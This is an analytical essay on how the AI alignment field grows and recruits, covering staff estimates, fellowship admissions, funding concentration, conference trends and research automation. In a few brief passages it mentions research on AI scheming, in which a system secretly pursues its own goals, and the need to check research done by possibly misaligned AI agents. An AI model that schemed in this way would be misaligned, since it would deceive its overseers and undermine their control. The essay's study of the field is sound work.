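*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100. Technical safety includes more than alignment, such as research on the security of AI systems.

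These figures are rough. McAleese listed 70 technical organisations and guessed the size of each after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work. The count leaves out people who do safety research at unlisted organisations. It may also be too low for the listed ones, since a reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people and the list has 30. Another reader noticed that the latest revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher.

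McAleese's fitted curve has technical staff growing by 21% a year. At that rate, the 604 people in 2025 imply about 340 in 2022, fairly close to the original figure of 300. The fitted rate for non-technical staff is about 30%, which implies roughly 230 people in 2022, more than twice the original 100. Part of the fivefold rise in non-technical staff may therefore come from a longer list of organisations. But the method overstates staff numbers in the early years, because it counts each organisation as having its 2025 staff from the day it opened.

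Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Extending the 21% trend would give about 730 technical staff, but some teams are growing much faster. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the training programme MATS, said early in 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

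### Who the training programmes admit

MATS places newcomers with established AI safety researchers for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS (2026) reports that it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021 and that many successful fellows have come from mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies. Kidd gave their median age as 27 and said that about 15% had a PhD and about 20% had no bachelor's degree. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 48% of the 63 people in the winter 2023–24 programme were studying for a degree.

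Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship. It says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, including some from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, and that applicants need neither a PhD nor machine learning experience. Neither programme gives the share of fellows from each discipline, the figure that would be most useful for testing the theories.

PIBBSS, a smaller programme, looks for researchers who have studied complex or intelligent behaviour in other fields. It reports that its fellows typically have at least a PhD.

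Most applicants to these programmes do not get an offer. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions for summer 2026, counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. Kidd gave similar figures for the previous programme and thought Anthropic's rate was about 2%.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
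| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows add up to more than the totals.

Many of those who get in stay in the field. In a survey that MATS published in 2024, 78% of the alumni who replied were doing alignment research (49% in a job or internship and 29% independently), while 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. But only 72 people replied, 46% of the alumni. If none of the others were doing alignment research, the share would be about 36%.

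MATS later reported that about 80% of all its alumni work in AI safety or security, including independent researchers who live on grants. About 10% of alumni have helped found an organisation or research team. Anthropic says it hired over 35% of its past fellows full time. PrincInt, the new name of the organisation behind PIBBSS, lists Anthropic, Google, Oxford, Harvard and the UK AI Security Institute among its fellows' destinations.

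*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several programmes, but only those who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Deciding which of them worked in AI safety also sometimes required subjective judgment. None of these sources can show how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship.

### Whether entrants bring their old methods

Some PIBBSS fellows look like the hybrids Ben-David and Collins described. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, brought mathematical training to singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how models such as neural networks learn. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and worked on a tool that breaks the activity inside a language model into separate features. Clarke found that the features do not occur independently, although researchers had often assumed they did.

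Jobs for such people are also appearing. PrincInt advertised postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. The research covers the mathematical foundations of interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), including renormalisation, a technique physicists use to relate a system's behaviour at different scales. These salaried posts, which apply physics and mathematics to AI safety, come close to hybrid roles.

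However, PIBBSS chose its fellows because they came from other fields, so they reveal little about entrants in general. MATS seems to reward people who already use the field's methods. According to the unsigned analysis, its score for applicants to the empirical track in summer 2026 was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

The technical part gave machine-learning engineering a weight of 50%, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the score for research skills by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants would each get 8 out of 10 on every part before this adjustment, the one with directly relevant experience scores 8 overall and the one from a distant field scores 6.4. MATS therefore applied an explicit pivot penalty before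 a mentor had read the application.

Alignment also fails to meet one of Ben-David and Collins's conditions, that posts should be easier to get in the field people enter than in the one they leave. One alignment programme rejects more than nine in ten applicants, so a mathematician looking for an easier job market would not choose it.

Demand for hybrids may grow. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most technical organisations wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, but a majority expected that people who create new agendas would become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine work. Kidd thought new agendas would usually come from people already expert in another subject.

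For now, the role-hybridization prediction holds for a small group that one programme deliberately selected. Most of the evidence suggests that most entrants learn machine learning and work much as other machine-learning researchers do.

### Whether poor prospects push people in

Most MATS fellows are too young for academic crowding to have affected them directly. Few have a doctorate, so few could have competed for a professorship and lost. A bad job market may still have put some of them off an academic career, but the MATS surveys do not report how fellows rated their prospects in the fields they left.

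A few alumni described what they had given up. One was pausing a PhD to join Anthropic, and another had left a machine-learning engineering job with harder technical problems. They do not seem to have lacked options, but a handful of comments cannot rule out crowding as a reason the others moved.

Alignment is itself becoming crowded for beginners. Kidd said that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the field was growing by about 25%. If applications grew by 50% a year and jobs by 25% for three years, the number of applicants per job would rise by 73%. According to the people MATS interviewed, the main obstacle is a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, rather than a lack of money, so organisations hire only those who need little help. Most of the interviewees' organisations also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

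In the payoff model of changing fields, a low chance of getting a post should discourage people from moving. But people risk little by trying alignment. The first MATS application form takes an hour or two, and the fellowship pays a stipend for 12 weeks, so a doctoral student can try the field and then return to their old one. This may explain why so many people apply to a field that can hire so few of them.

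Events in 2025 and 2026 could have provided a better test. The American government cut research grants in 2025, and AI systems then began producing important results in mathematics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a talk by the mathematician Daniel Litt, who described a worst case where AI produced so much advanced research that there was little incentive to keep human experts. Litt thought this unlikely but said that mathematicians urgently needed to adapt. In October, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reported grief and anger among mathematicians.

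Some mathematicians have left universities, but the reported destinations are not in alignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) names OpenAI, Google and start-ups that focus on mathematics, such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. Alignment organisations also want to recruit mathematicians. Iliad's *Announcing* invites applications to a 2026 alignment course that selects for ability in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. The course is evidence of demand for such people, but it doesn't show that conditions in their own fields are pushing them to leave.

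No published data yet show that grant cuts or AI's mathematical results have driven physicists or mathematicians into alignment. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, reports that applications to MATS rose from 1,296 for one programme to 2,210 for the next. This is the closest thing to evidence, but the second round closed on 18 January 2026, months before the talks and articles about the end of mathematics. MATS had also shortened its application form and begun to advertise. The crowding prediction therefore remains untested. To test it, the programmes would need to publish applicants' disciplines for each round and ask both rejected and successful applicants what jobs they could have had in their original fields.

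### Hinton, Bengio and the value of a reputation

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known scientists to have turned to AI risk. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That year both men signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

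Bengio went further into the field than Hinton, who has mainly used his reputation to warn the public and politicians. After its 2023 summit on AI safety, the British government chose Bengio to lead an international scientific report on the subject. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design safer AI systems. McAleese estimated that it had 10 staff.

Bourdieu's theory explains Hinton and Bengio's reception well. Alignment had no settled standards, and governments and journalists had a large influence on who counted as an expert, so famous newcomers could gain authority quickly. Both men also had little to lose. Hinton was 75 and Bengio had a permanent post in Montreal, so neither depended on former colleagues for a next job.

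Hinton and Bengio are weak evidence that scientists keep their reputations when they move to a distant field, because they hardly moved at all. They had helped to invent the methods they were warning about, and their technical knowledge was directly relevant. A famous chemist who took up alignment would be a much harder test. LeCun shared the Turing Award with them but rejected their warnings. Scientific capital can therefore explain why people listened to Hinton and Bengio, but not why they became worried and LeCun did not.

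Their arrival also came too late to explain the field's growth. McAleese's list includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and the estimated number of technical staff was already rising quickly from about 2020. This counts slightly against Frickel and Gross's proposition that complaints by eminent scientists help a movement emerge. The example of Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, partly supports the proposition, because he founded an alignment centre at Berkeley in 2016. But by then, people with little academic standing had been working on the problem for over a decade.

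Ordinary entrants have much less capital to convert, and employers discount what they have. The people MATS interviewed found academic references nearly useless because every professor calls their students brilliant, but gave a lot of weight to evaluations from AI safety researchers they knew. The doctoral applicants whom Xiang and colleagues studied may have faced the same problem, since a letter from the new field seemed to help them. In alignment, the capital prediction holds for a few very famous scientists and mostly fails for everyone else, who must earn a new reputation after they arrive.

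### How much contact matters

The theories of groups and movements fit the evidence better. The interviewees told MATS that the strongest reason to hire someone was having worked with them, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. They relied on this more than on credentials, interviews or publications, because they had too few supervisors to risk a bad hire.

Personal ties were even more important at the start. Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, which had no open applications, and said the organisers accepted people nominated from an introductory course on AI safety. Later programmes have also created contacts, much as Delbrück's summer course did for the phage group. In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% a mentor or adviser, though 15% had made none of the kinds of connection listed. One wrote that without the community they would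 probably be less committed to a career in AI safety.

References seem to help with admission to MATS as well. *MATS fellow selection*, a summary of the unsigned analysis, reports that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. Such references were less predictive of how mentors later rated a fellow's work. Connections may therefore get some people in ahead of equally able applicants who lack them. But mentors rated only the people who had been selected, who probably differed less from one another than applicants as a whole did, and that would weaken the link between references and ratings anyway.

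The contact prediction holds for getting a job in the field. It is less certain that contact comes before the decision to enter, because nobody has published how many of the 2,203 applicants already knew an alignment researcher. Some may have discovered the subject by reading and first met a researcher at an interview.

### Motives, money and jobs outside universities

Most of these theories explain changes of field by jobs, status and contacts, and they account poorly for someone who changes field to prevent a disaster. Moral concern clearly brings some people into alignment. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which had recently been $4,800 a month. Their career plans often describe how their work might make AI safer.

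These answers probably overstate the role of concern. MATS asked alumni for their "theory of change", meaning how their work would lead to a better outcome, which invites an unselfish answer. It also screens applicants partly on how well their theory of change fits the programme's aims, so people with other motives have reason to hide them. 70% did not say they would come without pay. The alumnus who was joining Anthropic reported hoping to influence safety policy, but also to gain experience, build a career and save money.

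Frickel and Gross's theory partly explains this, because the activists who founded genetic toxicology were also worried about the public. But in their theory, people are unhappy with the direction of a field. Some people who entered alignment had no previous field and were worried instead about what AI companies might build.

Many machine-learning researchers seem to have taken up alignment because its methods had obvious commercial value. An AI professor who had worked on alignment since its early days recalls being surprised by how few colleagues joined out of curiosity, although its problems were new and fundamental. Professors told students who wanted to work on it that it was a waste of time. Interest surged from 2020, when large language models had many abilities that users needed special skill to draw out, and alignment methods made the models do what people asked. Most of the researchers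 who came for commercial reasons did not take the risk of extinction seriously, though more of them began to worry in 2021 and 2022.

This is one person's memory, but the dates agree with McAleese's estimates, which show growth speeding up around 2020. Money for AI research was rising at the same time, so the effects of usefulness and job opportunities are hard to separate. None of the theories of migration would have singled out these researchers, because they did not have to leave their existing work. They could add alignment methods to it, much as physicists took up Feynman diagrams without joining a new specialty.

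Pay is the other major factor the theories leave out. Kidd estimated that a junior engineer at a leading AI company could earn about $350,000 a year, and that safety staff there earned the same as everyone else. The Fields Institute posts paid 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars. Salaries could easily explain why a young physicist leaves university research for an AI company, but not why the physicist then picks the safety team, since other teams at the company pay equally well. Non-profit organisations mostly pay less, so concern or interest probably matters more to people who choose to work there.

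Ben-David and Collins allowed for careers outside universities when they discussed British physiologists, and alignment researchers today are in a similar position. A 27-year-old with a paper and a good reference can join a company, a non-profit or a government institute without applying for a university job. Differences in academic standing and in the number of professorships should therefore affect the decision to enter alignment much less than they affected Wundt's decision to change fields.

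## Whether alignment is becoming a lasting specialty

People can enter alignment without waiting for a university post. The field will last only if someone keeps paying for the work and training successors, and the theories imply different answers about who will do this.

Alignment could become a separate specialty with its own positions, journals and students. This is the last of Mullins's stages, and Frickel and Gross would expect it of a movement that keeps its access to jobs and money. For that to happen, employers would have to treat certain jobs as alignment jobs and regularly hire people trained for them.

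Machine learning could instead absorb alignment, much as molecular biology absorbed the phage group. Abbott's account of hiring and degrees implies this, because people who work on a problem usually depend on jobs that disciplines control. For this to happen, ordinary machine-learning researchers would have to find alignment methods useful enough to adopt without joining a new community.

Alignment could also split into several fields, such as interpretability, AI security and governance. Abbott's theory of fractal distinctions predicts repeated quarrels over method, and Law's study of crystallographers shows that people who share a technique can form a specialty. But camps that quarrel can stay in the same field for decades, and they are likely to separate only if each has its own jobs, funding and places to publish.

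Different parts of alignment may have different fates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's rankings of its answers, began as alignment research and is now a standard way to build commercial language models. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field, reports a search that found 25 preprints on RLHF and related methods from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Many of the people who wrote them probably do not think of themselves as alignment researchers. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, was once central to alignment but has since shrunk.

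### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

A 2026 dataset estimates how much safety research reaches the main machine-learning conferences. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

| Conference year | Safety share | On safety | All papers |
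|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold. The conferences also grew, so safety's share rose about 25-fold.

The dataset leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much alignment research appears. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers are about control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were misaligned. The boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is also unclear. If the model had mislabelled 1% of the other papers from 2026 as safety, it would have added about 110 to the count.

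Errors of that size make it impossible to tell whether growth is approaching a ceiling. Safety's share grew by 172% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, which could be the start of the slowdown in a logistic curve. If a, b and c are the shares in three successive years, the logistic curve that passes through all three has the ceiling

K = [b²(a + c) − 2abc] / (b² − ac).

For 2024 to 2026, K is about 18% of accepted papers. If the model had found 934 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999, K would be about 10.5%. If it had found 1,064, b² would almost equal ac, and the growth would be exponential with no visible ceiling. Finding 65 fewer papers would therefore change the forecast to near-saturation, and finding 65 more would change it to unlimited growth. Including the missing conference could also change it. Preprint counts are also ambiguous. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 890 safety preprints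 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025, so the growth rate fell while the yearly increase got larger.

The compilers also searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then had a language model check the matches. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve, 150 (16%) had one.

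The compilers think they missed about 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 150 only to about 167. A more serious problem is that a professor who has worked on alignment for ten years counts as unlinked if neither their university group nor their funder is on the list, so the other 84% of papers did not all come from newcomers. Still, most of the growth seems to come from outside the organisations that built the field, as absorption would imply. Checking whether linked and unlinked papers cite one another would be a better test, and the compilers suggest it as future work.

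### A close community and its critics

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, studied the older community. They argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups were all interested in existential risk, the far future, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

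Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that sustain this community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe a typical recruit as a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job at an AI company and still reads the forums' research in the evenings. Frickel and Gross would see the campus groups and forums as places where a movement meets possible recruits. But Ahmed and colleagues chose activities where members gather and deliberately excluded parallel communities, so they were likely to find a coherent group. Their account probably describes the core of the field much better than the people who wrote the unlinked conference papers.

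Members of this core often publish outside journals and conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives speed as their main reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the pace of AI. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may also see little point in polishing a paper. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

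In 2023, researchers outside universities gave the AI professor David Krueger less flattering reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

Specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they ignore the academic literature. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. They noted that a small, overlapping group of people had written most of the scheming papers, and feared that these people's worries about AI led them to over-interpret what they saw.

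The second complaint would apply to many specialties, since small groups with overlapping authors are normal in science. The complaint about reinvention is more serious, though it may be becoming less true. Interpretability is the largest safety topic in the conference dataset, with 657 papers, so a lot of interpretability work now goes through academic review.

Close ties can also either help or hurt a group's chances of lasting. They make hiring easier, and they helped the phage group. But Muehlhauser's cases of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology suggest that a field can stunt its own growth through contempt for neighbouring scientists, who decide who gets university posts. Krueger reported that some established academics see people who post on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers publish, as overconfident amateurs.

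### Journals, degrees and institutes

Some alignment researchers are trying to combine the forums' speed with the standards of a journal. *The Alignment Journal* began inviting submissions in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. In *An Alignment Journal*, its founders complain that academic venues are slow and opaque, while forums lack depth and do not certify good work. The professors among the senior editors hold posts in established subjects such as electrical engineering, statistics and neuroscience, as Abbott would expect.

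Jacob Tsimerman, one of the journal's advisers, won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in arithmetic geometry. He has joined OpenAI's safety team while remaining a professor of mathematics in Toronto. He has moved much further from his original field than Hinton or Bengio did, and his reputation evidently counted in the new one.

Conferences offer less evidence of a separate specialty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected papers up to July 2025 for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* and found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. AI ethics has had two since 2018. The organisers of AAAI, a large general AI conference, gave alignment papers their own timetable for 2026, which recognises alignment as a distinct subject but keeps it inside the wider field.

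Degrees are beginning to appear. The University of Florida is developing a two-year master's in AI safety that combines technical training with ethics and policy. The International Programme on AI Evaluations, which ran from February to May 2026 with money from Open Philanthropy, required about a quarter of the work of a typical master's. Such courses can supply recruits, but doctoral supervision probably matters more for producing senior researchers. Some professors, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, already lead alignment groups within ordinary departments.

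Governments have created another kind of employer, with institutes for AI safety or security in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. But their priorities can change with politics. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* treats the British change as substantive, because the institute's agenda moved towards the risk of AI systems carrying out cyberattacks. People who study that risk may come to have more in common with computer-security researchers than with people who study agent foundations.

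### Dependence on a few funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) provides rough estimates of how much the main non-government funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
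| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from about 72% to 54%. This probably exaggerates how far funding has spread. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising grants for AI safety and related work, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Without its $250 million, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%. On the other hand, Coefficient's $1 billion is a budget for catastrophic risks in general, and some money appears in the table twice.

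The funders also rely partly on the same donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that the number of funders matters less than how heavily organisations depend on the largest one. This seems right, since an alignment group that lost Coefficient's support would struggle to replace it from funders a tenth of its size. But one patient funder can be enough, as when Britain's Medical Research Council supported the protein crystallographers for a decade before their first complete structure. Alignment also survived the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had planned to give away about $160 million.

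Governments have become important funders of AI safety, but they have probably not overtaken philanthropy. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that they did so around 2023, yet its largest government sources add up to about $339 million over several years, less than Manifund's estimate for Coefficient in 2025 alone. The paper reaches its conclusion by comparing individual grants that its author could document, and many of Coefficient's are missing.

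### Theory against experiment

The editors of *The Alignment Journal* mainly want theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments whose importance does not depend on a particular model or dataset. They will normally reject benchmark papers without review, along with interpretability papers that report what researchers found inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The machine-learning conferences favour nearly the opposite. Besides the 657 papers on interpretability, they accepted 457 on alignment training but only 27 on agent foundations.

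If the journal succeeds, theorists and experimenters could have separate places to publish, which is one condition for the specialty to split. They do not yet have separate funding, because the same philanthropists pay for both kinds of work.

The contrast also reappears on the experimental side, as Abbott would predict. A former OpenAI researcher has complained that much alignment research tests only whether a method will work in the short term, and wants more experiments aimed at explaining surprising behaviour. The head of an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise very capable AI systems replied that some of these recommendations would hinder real scientific progress. Both favour experiments but disagree about their purpose, and such a disagreement could go on for years without splitting the field.

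### Safety and AI ethics

The division between AI safety and AI ethics is deeper. Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination by hiring software, and many of them think that talk of human extinction distracts from people AI already hurts. Some safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss catastrophic risks without good arguments.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then classified each author by the keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. If authors who worked purely on one subject or the other had paired up at random, the figure would have been about half.

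Roytburg and Miller also found that only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer co-author links. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.

The separation between safety and ethics researchers is real, but Roytburg and Miller probably overstate it. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists, so these authors outnumber either camp. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people link the camps, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety or ethics.

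Co-authorship data do not show whether ethics and safety researchers read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both. Ethics papers covered injustice and existing harms more, while safety papers covered risks from future capabilities more. Some of this contrast comes from the sampling, because the ethics papers came from two conferences and most of the safety papers came from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers.

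Abbott's theory of splitting does not fit the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment well, because the two groups did not start as one. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and alignment partly to older problems in control theory. They also warn that many people fit neither stereotype.

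The groups could still merge if they came to share a name and employers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple definition of safety research as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would fit this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

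### Posts at AI companies

Specialties have survived on jobs outside universities before. Psychoanalysts lived on fees from patients, and the German army and industry gave experimental psychologists work when philosophers did not want them. AI companies have more money than either of those sources, but they can change their plans quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders left.

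University institutes can close too. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the places where the field began, closed a month before the Superalignment team did. But a professor with a permanent post can usually keep working on an unfashionable problem after an institute closes, which a company researcher cannot count on.

A specialty's survival depends more on the whole job market than on any one team. Suppose ten companies each have a safety team, and each team has a 10% chance of closing in any year. A given team has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years, but the chance that all ten close by then is about 1.4%. This assumes that closures are independent. A fall in AI revenue could hit every company in the same year, which would make losing most of the jobs at once much more likely.

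Companies also control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. In Hagstrom's account, scientists earn recognition by giving their results away, so a company that withholds results also limits its employees' standing outside the company.

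The companies still work with outside researchers, however. Google DeepMind researchers are authors on 107 of the safety papers in the conference dataset, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Many of these papers had lead authors who worked elsewhere, so company staff are helping to train people outside their own teams.

Companies can therefore provide many of the jobs that universities provided in earlier cases, at least for research that makes their products more useful or protects them from scandal. Research without such benefits, including much of agent foundations, will probably continue to depend on philanthropists and a few professors. If so, company jobs make alignment more likely to be absorbed into machine learning, because they pay best for the parts of alignment that machine learning researchers already want.

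### When AI systems do the research

All of these theories assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

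These figures cover OpenAI's research in general, and alignment tasks may be easier or harder. At these success rates, people still have plenty to do. Suppose a project consists of five tasks of two to four hours, and success on one does not affect the others. Agents would finish about 2% of such projects unaided (0.46⁵). In March, when they succeeded on single tasks half as often, they would have finished 0.06%, so doubling the single-task rate makes unaided completion 32 times more common. Doubling it again would require near-perfect agents, but raising it to 80% would let them finish 33% of projects unaided.

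AI agents could weaken the training of new alignment researchers before replacing senior ones. Newcomers learn largely by doing small tasks under supervision, and agents are taking over those tasks. The laser builders Harry Collins studied could not learn their skill from documents alone, and alignment researchers who have never run an experiment may have similar trouble learning to judge one. Employers would save money at first but be short of experienced supervisors some years later.

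Publication counts would also become a worse measure of the community's size. If 100 researchers write 200 papers a year, and agents later let 50 researchers write 300, the number of papers rises even though the specialty has lost half its members.

The cost of agents may also move research towards rich organisations. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used agents costing up to $23,000 a day, although OpenAI still considers people central to the work. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $5.75 million, more than the smallest fund on Manifund's list expected to give away in 2026. Coefficient has granted $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that plans to automate much of its alignment research, so philanthropists can pay for some work on this scale, but they are unlikely to do so for dozens of small groups.

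Automation also creates work for alignment researchers, because someone has to check research done by AI systems that may be misaligned. A specialty could form around this checking even if AI agents ran nearly all the experiments. It would need far fewer people than the field employs now, but they would still need somewhere to learn the work.
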